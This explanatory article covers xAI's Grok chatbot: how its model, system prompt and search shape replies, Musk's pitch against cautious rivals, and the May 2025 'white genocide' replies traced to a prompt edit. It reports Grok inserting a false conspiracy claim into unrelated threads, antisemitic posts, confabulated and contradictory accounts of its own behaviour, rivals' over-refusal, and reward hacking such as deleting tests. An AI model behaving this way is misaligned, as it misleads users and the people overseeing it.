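# xAI's Grok controversies and the developer that courts provocation

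## What Grok is and why most AI companies avoid embarrassment

Grok is a chatbot released in November 2023 by xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded that March with eleven researchers. People can use it through its own app and website, in Tesla cars, and on X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022, when it was called Twitter. Musk took the name from a verb in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it means to understand something completely. He has promoted Grok from the start as a chatbot that answers what its rivals refuse. It is now at least as well known for its scandals. In May 2025 it inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies, and in July it posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Around the end of that year, it produced sexualized images of real people at users' request.

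Grok's features had about 117 million monthly users on 31 March 2026, up from about 89 million at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*. The figures come from SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which now owns xAI. SpaceX counts any account holder who used one of these features at least once in thirty days, so the total includes casual users as well as paying subscribers.

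xAI has changed its owner and its name more than once, though Musk has controlled it throughout. It began as a public-benefit corporation, a company that binds itself to some public purpose alongside profit, and had dropped that status by May 2024. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for the company's sale of shares to the public in June 2026, gives the dates of two mergers. On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X, which put the chatbot and the network where it posts under one roof, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI. By the end of that March all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left. The company became SpaceXAI in July. In October, as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026), Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Trump called for a shift to that term. But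 xAI is the name under which it did nearly everything that made Grok notorious.

### How an @grok reply comes about

X users can ask Grok about a post by replying with the handle @grok and a question, often just "is this true?". The @grok account answers publicly in the same thread, under the product's own name and sometimes in the middle of an argument. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 of these exchanges from the period between 7 March 2025, when X introduced the feature, and 28 May. Users made 79.8% of the requests inside an existing conversation. They mostly wanted information (36.6%) or a check on a claim (17.8%), and the most common topic was politics. Other social networks have tended to keep their assistants in private chats, as Meta does on Instagram.

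Several things combine to produce that reply, and they differ a great deal in how easily anyone can change them.

Grok's foundation model is a language model, a neural network that xAI trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, some of it from X. This training gives the network its knowledge and its ability to imitate almost any kind of writer, including encyclopedists and trolls. xAI then trains it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers until it behaves like an assistant. Part of this work was done by data annotators, who write and grade such samples and were xAI's largest division until the company laid off 500 of them in September 2025. The tendencies the network acquires in either stage are spread over billions of numbers, so an engineer can't remove a tendency by opening the file and deleting it.

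The system prompt, by contrast, is ordinary text. It contains standing instructions on what tone to take, when to search and what to avoid. The developer's software places it before every conversation, and the user normally does not see it. xAI publishes versions of its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where its page still carried the name SpaceXAI after July 2026. The collection includes prompts for "our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X", so the public bot and the private app can run on different instructions. The files are templates, with slots that software fills at each request.

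An early dispute over one of these instructions showed how casually someone could alter them. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer at the time, explained that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks such matters on his blog, reproduced the post, including Babuschkin's argument that users should be able to see what xAI asks of Grok. Willison also noticed that the history of xAI's published prompts was missing a line that the company later blamed for the antisemitic posts of July 2025. The published prompts are therefore good evidence of what xAI chose to show, but less reliable as a record of what Grok was running on any given day.

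The system prompt is followed by the user's question, the surrounding thread, and any results from a search of X or the web. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of text. Training teaches it to give the developer's instructions more weight than a stranger's post, but nothing strictly separates the two, so a post can still influence its answers. In July 2025, for example, users asked Grok 4, then only days old, for its surname. It has none, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought about an issue, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison quoted xAI's explanation and its remedy, which was to "tweak" the prompts, chiefly by adding a line requiring Grok to rely on independent analysis. xAI thus addressed a problem that came from search by changing the system prompt, without retraining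 the model.

Finally, the @grok account posts the result. A developer can filter the result before this step, delete the post afterwards, or turn off the account's replies.

| Layer | Who shapes it | How fast it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation model | xAI, through its choice of data and training methods | Months |
| Later training | xAI and its annotators | Days to weeks, plus testing |
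| System prompt | xAI, in plain sentences | Minutes |
| Thread and search results | Users of X and anyone who publishes online; xAI decides when to search | New with every request |
| Public posting | xAI, through filters, deletions and switches | Minutes |

xAI's release dates fit these rough figures. Nearly five months passed between Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. Before it announced Grok 4.1, a smaller revision, in November of that year, xAI tried it out quietly on live traffic for two weeks. In the summer of 2026 revisions came about every five or six weeks, up to Grok 4.7 in September, which Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, covered.

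Differences in how quickly each layer can be changed help identify the cause of an incident. If a strange behaviour appears overnight in thousands of unrelated conversations and is gone by evening, the foundation model is an unlikely cause, because nobody could have retrained it twice in a day. If the behaviour survives repeated prompt edits, training becomes the likelier source. But the layers also interact. An instruction to be blunt may produce dry remarks from one model and slurs from another, depending on what each learned in training. Blaming the prompt can therefore correctly identify the trigger but leave out most of the explanation.

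### The ordinary cost of a public failure

Most AI companies treat an offensive answer as a business problem, whatever else they think of it. Preventing such answers is usually called brand safety. Advertisers used the term for keeping their ads away from content that would taint them, and for AI developers it means keeping a product from producing output that would embarrass the company or its business partners. The company is trying to avoid reputational damage, the loss it suffers when customers, advertisers, investors, staff or officials think worse of it.

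Most AI companies avoid embarrassment because it can lose them business. When a chatbot produces something vile, a user posts a screenshot. Reporters pick it up and name the company in their headlines, not the user who may have spent an hour coaxing out the answer. Business customers wonder what the same model might tell their own clients, some advertisers pause their spending, and an official who was about to sign a contract asks for an explanation. To stop the losses, the company makes the product more cautious. Microsoft went further in 2016 and withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch, after users had steered it into racist posts.

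Having learned from the episode, other developers pay testers to provoke their models before release, train the models to decline whole classes of request, and write careful system prompts. They tend to grow more cautious over time because a single racist answer can draw a week of news coverage, while a user who meets a needless refusal complains and moves on.

Fixes made in response to embarrassment also tend to accumulate in the system prompt, because it is the easiest layer to change. A company under pressure from reporters can rewrite it the same day. If the underlying tendency came from training, the new prompt suppresses it without removing it, and another instruction can bring it back.

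SpaceX described the possible losses to prospective shareholders in unusual detail. If Grok's output is harmful, or merely alleged to be, the company "could continue to be subjected to claims and investigations" and its brand could suffer. Advertisers on X generally have no long-term commitments and may cut their spending. Offensive content could also drive users off X, which would reduce subscriptions and could hold back Grok, since it learns partly from posts there. Engineers are in demand elsewhere, and the company has lost some to competitors. Federal agencies accounted for about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and they can end a contract at their own convenience. Very little of that revenue is related to chatbots, but since the merger of February 2026 the same company has been responsible for both Grok's replies and the government's rocket launches, so it has more to lose than a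 young AI firm would.

However, companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so these passages identify where a loss might come from but don't establish that Grok has caused one. The advertising figures don't establish that either. Twitter took in $4.4 billion in 2022, about 90% of it from advertising, according to Social Media Today, and X sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025, so advertising revenue fell by more than half. But Grok did not reply to posts on X in its present form until March 2025, after more than two years of other upheavals at X, and the totals don't show how much of the decline is due to Grok.

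### What the argument takes for granted

Embarrassment disciplines a company only if people see the failure and the audience that matters disapproves of it. That audience must also be able to leave or punish the company, and the company must care.

@grok fails in public, but Bobek and colleagues found that its replies rarely reach anyone beyond the person who asked, and that 76.8% of users had called on it only once. A bad reply becomes a scandal when somebody with a following spreads it. Public posting does give outsiders a record they can search. *@GrokSet* (2026), a research collection covering March to early October 2025, holds 182,707 threads and almost 1.1 million posts, and no outsider could assemble the equivalent for private chats with a rival's assistant. Deletion leaves gaps in the record. Bobek and colleagues had to leave out exchanges in which either post had disappeared, and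 a company is most likely to remove the replies it most regrets.

Advertisers, subscribers and shareholders differ in their power to punish the company. Advertisers can leave quickly, and subscribers can cancel. SpaceX shareholders can sell, but they have little hope of changing the management. Before the share sale, the company expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes afterwards, enough to choose the whole board.

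Press outrage hurts a company only when people with money or authority share it, and they may not. A chatbot that some customers find abusive may appeal more to others who find it candid. Officials also differ, and they change with elections, so an incident that would end a contract under one administration might draw no comment under another. SpaceX told investors that its relations with federal agencies, and how favourably they treat it in regulation and purchasing, may depend on which party holds the presidency or Congress.

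How much a company minds embarrassment depends on who runs it and what they count as a loss. xAI cares to some extent, since it announced fixes for the Grok 4 faults and said it had acted on them immediately. Yet it has also sold settings that appeal because they lack restraint, including Spicy mode for sexual images and video and Unhinged mode for abusive voice conversation. SpaceX warned investors that both were sources of regulatory and reputational risk, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the company as saying it designed such modes for "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs". A developer that discloses these risks and keeps selling the features has knowingly accepted the possible embarrassment.

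If many of the people who matter to a company enjoy what scandalizes everyone else, and the man who controls it doesn't consider the scandal much of a loss, the company faces little or no pressure to be cautious. The pressure may even encourage it to be less cautious. The failure is still visible and critics can still leave, but that leaves open the question of what restrains the developer.

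## The promise to answer what other chatbots refuse

Musk described the chatbot he wanted months before xAI had one. On 17 April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to make sense of the universe. The name was a dig at ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk worried OpenAI was training it "to be politically correct". Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and left in 2018, had been making this criticism for months. "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly," he wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in December 2022. ("Woke" once meant alert to racial injustice, but by then the American right used it as a term of abuse for left-wing attitudes to race, sex and gender.) On Carlson's programme he accused OpenAI of "training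 the AI to lie", according to Gizmodo Australia.

Musk also presented TruthGPT as a safety project. *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI* reports his argument that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would probably not wipe out humanity, since people are "an interesting part of the universe". He was thus claiming both that rival chatbots were biased and that the bias endangered everyone.

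By the time xAI launched Grok, on 3 November 2023, the pitch had become much more playful. *Announcing Grok* (2023) said the chatbot was modelled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science fiction, and was intended to "answer almost anything". It described Grok as having "a rebellious streak" and willing to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". xAI also wanted to serve people of all political views, "subject to the law", and promised to work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. It admitted that Grok, like other language models, could produce false or contradictory information. The announcement did not use the word "woke", but Musk did, and opposition to it became the core of the brand. The anti-"woke" pitch was that rival chatbots were politically biased and too cautious, and that Grok was neither.

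### How the promise became a set of products

Early versions of Grok had a switch for "Fun mode", which the chatbot itself described as "edgy". In an example shared by an X employee, a user asked for a vulgar answer on when it is appropriate to listen to Christmas music. Grok replied "whenever the hell you want" and added a crude remark about a candy cane for anyone who objected. ChatGPT would have discussed Christmas music just as readily, so Fun mode added only the swearing. Vice called the mode "incredibly cringey", and Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge complained that Grok was never rude to the person asking, as someone genuinely funny might be. xAI removed the switch in December 2024. But *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots and conspiracy theories, noted that users could still get the mode back by typing "activate fun mode", which suggests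 that it was mostly an instruction about style.

The image generator released in August 2024 was a bigger departure. It ran on Flux, a model from the startup Black Forest Labs, and accepted requests that other services blocked at once. A reporter for The Verge obtained pictures of named politicians, celebrities, copyrighted cartoon characters, terrorism and drug use. Grok refused only one of the reporter's requests, for an image of a naked woman. Other users said they could get images of Mickey Mouse shooting children by rewording their requests. That December, xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora. It also drew public figures and other companies' characters with few restrictions, but refused to produce nudes.

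xAI gave up that last restraint in 2025. Unhinged voice mode, which followed the release of Grok 3 early that year, let users hold a spoken conversation with a combative personality, while the voice assistants of the leading rivals stayed polite. In July xAI added "companions", animated characters that talk with the user. One of them, Ani, is a sexualized anime woman with a setting for explicit conversation. Another was a foul-tempered red panda called Bad Rudi who insulted users and tried to recruit them into a gang devoted to chaos. Users complained about him and xAI toned him down, so even Grok's own customers had limits. On 28 July the company released Grok Imagine, which makes images and six-second videos, with a Spicy mode that allowed nudity. The best-known image tools barred it. Smaller firms had sold erotic chatbots and image generators for years, but none had a major social network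 to promote them on. (What users did to pictures of real people with Grok's image tools comes later.)

By the summer of 2025, the features that most clearly set Grok apart had little to do with answering questions. In a 2026 filing, SpaceX told investors that the Spicy and Unhinged modes "may be more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings", PC Gamer reported. The same passage also described such modes as more "candid", which seems to equate harshness with frankness.

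### The case that a polite AI is a dangerous one

Musk gave the fullest version of his safety argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that making an AI politically correct means making it say "things that it doesn't believe", and that an AI built that way can "go insane and do terrible things".

The strongest form of the argument is roughly as follows. A language model picks up a great deal of accurate information from its training text. If the people grading its answers in later training penalize true but unwelcome statements and reward false but acceptable ones, the model learns to give answers that conflict with that information. It may carry the habit into subjects unrelated to politics. This is a nuisance while people can still check its answers. Once it designs things they can't check, they depend on its honesty, which the developer has trained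 out of it.

That version doesn't depend on anyone's politics and would apply equally to an AI trained to flatter a government or its developer's chief executive. Musk's critics accept part of it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a longstanding critic of the AI industry, agreed that unsolved problems of truthfulness and reliability are a risk for AI safety. But he also objected that nobody will be credible about truth without first learning to "separate the truth from the politics" (Zahn, 2023, *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'*).

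Musk's favourite illustration is HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He was already using it in July 2023, according to the encyclopedia entry *xAI (company)*. He told Patel that HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and also to keep them from knowing about it, so it decided to deliver them dead. His lesson was that nobody should make an AI lie. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded instead that HAL did what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted. Musk's reading has some support, because secrecy is part of HAL's dilemma. But a completely honest AI could do just as much harm if its orders conflicted or were badly worded.

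Patel's own objection was more fundamental, because most of the computing power companies use for this later training goes into problem-solving, not politics. The model attempts a task, an automatic checker scores the result, and training reinforces whatever scored well. A model can therefore earn its reward by cheating, for instance by deleting the test its code was supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can teach a model to deceive people even if nobody asks it about politics. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since a rocket engine either works or doesn't. Patel pointed out that a model could get the physics right and still mislead people about what it had done. Musk replied only that people already fool one another constantly. His technical answer was to build tools that trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin inside the model. He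 said Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had "done a good job" on this.

Patel also asked why an AI that seeks the truth should be kind. Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, and few people would have wanted them to become more powerful. Musk replied that such scientists were stuck in a system they couldn't escape. This doesn't answer the question, though it may excuse some of them, because their accurate physics served their regimes whatever they thought. When pressed, he said that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying.

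That leaves a narrower but sound conclusion, that developers should not train an AI to assert what its own information contradicts. Much of what Musk calls political correctness doesn't involve such assertions. A chatbot that declines to discuss a subject isn't lying unless it falsely claims not to know the answer. It also isn't lying when it chooses a gentler word or mentions the other side's case.

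xAI has itself given Grok an instruction of the kind the argument warns against. In February 2025 users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that "mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This was the change that Babuschkin, the chief engineer, said an employee had made without asking anyone. Fortune (2025) reported his further explanation, that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk had no part in it. xAI reverted the line as soon as users pointed it out, which counts in favour of publishing prompts. While the line was there, though, it kept a whole class of evidence from affecting Grok's answers. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had predicted something like this in 2023. "I think what he means by 'truth' is 'agrees with me,'" he told Zahn.

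### Candour, compliance and rudeness

Musk's pitch runs together stating unpopular truths, refusing fewer requests and being rude. Grok's own record shows that each can occur without the others.

In January 2025 a user asked Grok whether Musk was a good person, and it answered with a long list of criticisms, including his dealings with accounts that had a history of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) quoted the end of the reply, which said that others might see him as a visionary and that whether he is "bad" is subjective. Musk's character is a matter of judgment, but his posts and people's reactions to them are matters of fact, and Grok described them publicly on a product he owns without insulting anyone. Marcus got a similar result, and his *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"* sets Musk's statement that such adherence "is the only way to build safe AI" beside Grok's assessment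 that Musk showed "a casual disregard for vetting" what he shared.

Refusing fewer requests does not necessarily make an AI system more truthful. Grok's 2024 image generator produced more falsehoods by complying with requests to show politicians doing things they had never done. Refusing less does not necessarily cause offence either, since many people only wanted a picture of a cartoon character that Disney's lawyers would object to.

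At launch, Grok could be rude and still refuse to answer. According to *Elon Musk's X.AI Reveals Generative AI Chatbot Grok* (2023), it responded sarcastically to questions it would not answer, where ChatGPT simply declined. Musk advertised this with a screenshot in which a user asked how to make cocaine. Grok gave a mock recipe too vague to follow, then said it was joking and told the user not to try, so the user got no more information than ChatGPT would have given.

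Musk has also treated brevity as a kind of honesty. In February 2026 he called Grok 4.20 "BASED", internet slang for admirably unconcerned with what others think, saying it alone did not equivocate when asked if America is on stolen land. *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*, in International Business Times UK, reported that Grok had answered "No" while some rivals called the question complex, and that Musk called them "weak sauce". But the answer depends on which land is meant and what counts as stealing. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld compensation to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in breach of a treaty. Someone who read only Grok's answer would know less about this than someone who read the equivocal ones.

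The three may occur together at xAI partly because of how Musk views safety. An anonymous former employee told The Verge, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. If that description is right, Musk would see every restraint xAI removes as a gain in honesty, whether or not removing it helps Grok say anything true.

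### Whether rivals suppressed accurate answers

Musk's complaint about refusals is better founded than his critics tend to admit. In April, The Washington Times (2023) described examples that conservatives had been posting for months. ChatGPT had declined to argue one side of disputes over climate change and gender identity, and in one viral exchange it wouldn't utter a racial slur even to save the world from nuclear devastation. These anecdotes don't prove much, because people shared them for their absurdity. Refusing to utter the slur didn't hide any fact, and refusing to argue one side of a dispute may withhold a bad argument as easily as a good one.

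Stronger evidence came in February 2024, when Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms for users who asked for soldiers of 1943. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended the feature and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range was plainly wrong. It added that the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. This is close to what Musk alleges, since Google trained its product to be socially acceptable and the result was historical falsehood and needless refusals. The embarrassment also pushed Google to correct the excessive caution.

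The study by FitzGerald and colleagues supports this. In November 2024, they posed as someone "casually curious" and asked seven chat systems, counting Grok's Fun mode separately, scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories. They concluded that developers design their safeguards very selectively and seem especially worried about their products appearing racist. If so, the caution depends on what would embarrass the company, not only on what is false or harmful. They also argue that a blunt refusal may be nearly as damaging as an endorsement, because it can entrench the belief. They cite an experiment in which long conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by around 20%, an effect that lasted more than two months.

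That experiment is a good argument for answering questions that other chatbots refuse. But the chatbot that changed people's minds was made by the company Musk accuses of training AI to lie, and it persuaded them by responding to their evidence, not by being edgy.

Rival chatbots also do have a political lean. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) cites a Washington Post finding that leading models tend to give neutral or left-leaning answers to political questions. Refusals are probably not the main cause. Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zahn of a view that most of the text used to train ChatGPT leaned left. A developer that trains on similar text and only removes the refusals should expect a similar lean, and this seems to have happened to xAI. Early users found Grok's answers progressive on several issues, and Musk promised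 to move it towards neutral. He treated the answers as a fault, although nobody had shown that they were less accurate than the ones he wanted.

### A constitution for Grok

"Truth-seeking" is a usable instruction for factual questions, but it helps much less when a user asks for a picture of a neighbour in a bikini. In January 2026, amid worldwide anger over sexualized images, Musk posted that Grok should have a "moral constitution" (Sharma, 2026, *"Grok should have a moral constitution," says Elon Musk*). In AI, a constitution is a document that sets out what values a model should have and how it should behave. McMullan and Frazier's stricter definition also requires the developer to train the model on the document and give it authority over other instructions.

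Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude within days. Musk responded that any AI company "is destined to become the opposite of its name", so Anthropic would end up "Misanthropic", according to Storyboard18. When the philosopher William MacAskill offered to help write a constitution for Grok, Musk criticized him and Amanda Askell, who leads that work at Anthropic, for not having children. "Constitutions should not be written by hypocrites," he wrote in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, referring to MacAskill's years of warnings about falling birth rates. Musk did not indicate what Grok's constitution should contain.

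By August 2026 xAI had still not published a detailed behavior specification for Grok. McMullan and Frazier found that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone specifications, and they explicitly excluded xAI's raw system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) had listed no detailed specification for Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama or the leading Chinese models either, but those companies don't market their chatbots as more honest than others. Without a written standard, outsiders can't tell whether a particular answer is a fault or what xAI intended.

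Instead, xAI has a mission statement and Musk's remarks. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) describes the company's aim as understanding the universe "through maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". Musk told Patel that Grok should say things that are "correct, not politically correct", and reason from true axioms that don't contradict each other. In March he posted that xAI keeps the honest models and discards the "Decepticons", the villains of the *Transformers* films. Basenor's *Elon Musk on Grok AI Safety*, on the blog of a firm that sells Tesla accessories, reported the joke but not how xAI tells the honest models from the others.

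In August he described Grok's politics quite differently. He wrote that other chatbots reflect the views of the San Francisco Bay Area, whereas "Grok is California plus Texas, so more centered", a remark quoted in Basenor's *What Shapes Grok's Political Alignment?* (2026). Such balance may be a reasonable aim for a chatbot with users in both states, but it is a different aim from truth. When Californians and Texans disagree about a fact, one side may be right, and a developer that aims for the middle will then have trained its model to say something false because more people find it acceptable.

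## The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, a baseball account on X tagged @grok to ask for the season's statistics of Gunnar Henderson, the Baltimore Orioles' shortstop. Grok supplied one. Then it turned to "the South African context": a protest song called "Kill the Boer", attacks on farms, and claims of "white genocide". For several hours it did much the same to people who had asked about a wrestling match, a haircut or the renaming of HBO's streaming service. Renée DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, recounts a reply of this kind under a video of a kitten playing with water droplets in a sink. One user even got the lecture in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, the *Star Wars* character, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*

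### A false claim with powerful supporters

The claim about South Africa is that Black South Africans are murdering white people, especially farmers, as part of a deliberate plan to get rid of them. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy Theory* likens it to the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that global elites are replacing white populations with people of other races.

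White farmers have been murdered in South Africa, but nobody has shown that anyone is trying to destroy them as a group because of who they are, which is what genocide means. The country has one of the highest murder rates in the world and the violence affects every group, as Straight Arrow News' *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa* points out. Police recorded more than 26,000 murders in 2024 and linked 44 to farming communities. In February 2025, a Cape Town judge ruling on a bequest to an Afrikaner group dismissed the supposed genocide as imaginary.

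Believers in the genocide claim also point to a land reform law. White people make up 7.3% of the population and own 72% of agricultural holdings, according to Vice, and the law is meant to narrow that gap. Whatever its merits, it is not a plan to kill people. The song "Kill the Boer" dates from the struggle against apartheid, and "Boer" in it refers to a white farmer. Musk and others interpret the song as a call to murder, but South African courts have treated it as protected speech.

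Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people" well before Grok's replies, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). President Trump took up the claim too. On 12 May his administration, which had suspended refugee admissions for almost everyone else, welcomed 59 white South Africans as refugees.

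The next day Musk shared a video of a road lined with white crosses, with the words "So many crosses". The original poster had written that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. X users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the crosses belonged to a monument to murdered farmers of any race. This reply publicly contradicted Musk the day before Grok began raising the subject with other users.

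### From Wednesday morning to Thursday night

xAI later dated the change that caused the trouble to "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on Wednesday. California was on daylight time in May, so the label is slightly wrong, but reporters took it to mean 6:15 in New York. Users noticed the strange replies that afternoon, according to The New York Times' *Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025). Either the edit took hours to show its full effect or people took hours to compare notes. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Short-Circuits With 'White Genocide' Rants* dated the first replies to Tuesday, which would put them before the edit, but the other accounts agree on Wednesday.

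When users told Grok that it was off topic, it apologized and then returned to the subject of South Africa. NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025) quotes its reply to one user: "I'm not going erratic."

The replies were less one-sided than many headlines suggested. The one about Henderson said that official data showed farm murders were part of broader crime, and that there was "no conclusive evidence of genocide per mainstream analyses". Others called the subject complex or highly debated. That was still misleading, because it presented a false claim as an open controversy to people who were discussing baseball. But it doesn't seem that the model had come to treat the claim as true.

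The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Meanwhile, Sam Altman of OpenAI joked that he was sure xAI would provide "a full and transparent explanation soon", but that it would make sense only "in the context of white genocide in South Africa".

xAI's explanation came late on Thursday, in a post on X that VentureBeat reproduced in full. An "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". This violated the company's "internal policies and core values", and whoever did it had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. xAI promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would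 add checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review. And it would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. (How well these measures worked is a matter for a later section.)

The statement contained no apology. DiResta compares it with Google's response to the Gemini pictures of 2024. The executive in charge apologized, and Musk said another senior executive spent an hour on the phone with him and promised to fix the bias. When Grok went wrong, Musk kept posting about South African politics and his character in the video game *Diablo*. He had not directly acknowledged the replies when DiResta wrote.

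### How one instruction reached every thread

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that a single edit to the system prompt can change the answer to every user's next question, because the prompt precedes every request and takes priority over what users type.

This explains how the topic could appear everywhere at once, but not why Grok brought it up where it plainly didn't belong. A press officer told "if it comes up, say this" knows to wait until it comes up. A language model has only the text in front of it, and it has been trained to follow the developer's part of that text. If the instruction asks for a statement about South Africa and doesn't clearly limit when to make it, the model can follow the instruction and still answer the user by adding the statement after the answer. Many of the replies do this, addressing the shortstop or the streaming service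 and then starting a new sentence with "Regarding".

Conflicting instructions may account for the hedging. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can act unpredictably when a hidden instruction conflicts with others from the platform or the user. If somebody told Grok to treat the genocide as real, that instruction would have conflicted with what it had learned in training and with its other instructions to look for the truth, which could plausibly have led to the phrase "highly debated."

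Grok did not bring up genocide in every reply. When Gizmodo (2025) asked it "is this true" under a famous joke post about candles, the answer did not mention the subject. Chatbot output is partly random, and each thread gives the model different text to work from, so an instruction can affect replies in most conversations but not all.

### Weighing the possible causes

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photograph from the Westminster dog show and asking, "is this true?" The answer began, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial". She told the Associated Press, in The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with South Africa's racial politics?* (2025), that chatbots normally vary their wording and their points a good deal, but Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had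 "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

Before xAI explained the replies, 404 Media asked Riedl and Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta what had caused them. Both pointed to the system prompt. Guzdial reasoned that a subtler change to the model's internal numbers would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make, whereas this change was "clearly rolled out quickly and haphazardly".

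Riedl also considered fine-tuning, meaning further training on new sample answers. If engineers overdo it, the model applies what it learned where it doesn't belong, which fits what Grok was doing. The sudden onset and quick recovery don't rule this out, because a company can prepare a retrained model over several days and switch it on overnight, and xAI could have switched the old version back on in minutes. The form of the replies is better evidence against fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned too heavily would probably have muddled its answers, whereas Grok usually answered the question and then added a separate paragraph. That isn't conclusive, because in some replies, such as the one Golbeck received, Grok ignored the question.

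Another possible explanation was a technique Anthropic demonstrated in 2024. Its researchers found the pattern of activity inside Claude that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the altered chatbot recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. "One doesn't do that by accident," Riedl said of this kind of change, adding that he "wouldn't put it past certain individuals" to demand it. But the technique takes much more work than typing a sentence into a prompt. It also made the bridge part of Claude's answers, whereas Grok mostly answered the question before bringing up South Africa.

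The explanation that fits worst is poisoned data, which is text that outsiders plant where a model will learn from it or find it in a search. Planted training text would have had no effect until the next round of training, and xAI could not have removed its influence in an afternoon. Search results can change within hours, and X was full of arguments about South Africa that week. Those arguments might well have distorted an answer about refugees, but a search for Gunnar Henderson's statistics should not have returned them.

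A prompt edit is therefore the best explanation, and xAI confirmed it. xAI also said the edit was unauthorized, but the same evidence does not support that claim, because an instruction Musk had approved would have produced the same replies.

### Why Grok is a poor witness

Many users simply asked Grok what had happened. Over two days it gave at least four incompatible answers.

Grok told some users that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to address the topic. When CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote "white genocide", it denied this, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025), Grok gave an elaborate technical story that a fine-tuning update had "over-weighted" related concepts because the topic was popular on X. After xAI's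 statement, it blamed "some rogue employee". When a journalist asked whether that employee was Musk, Grok replied that the boss would hardly need to act in secret.

Grok had no access to xAI's records of who changed what, and it can't inspect its own training. A language model will still produce a plausible explanation when asked for one. The explanation Grok gave Mediaite was full of engineering terms and contradicted what xAI announced soon afterwards.

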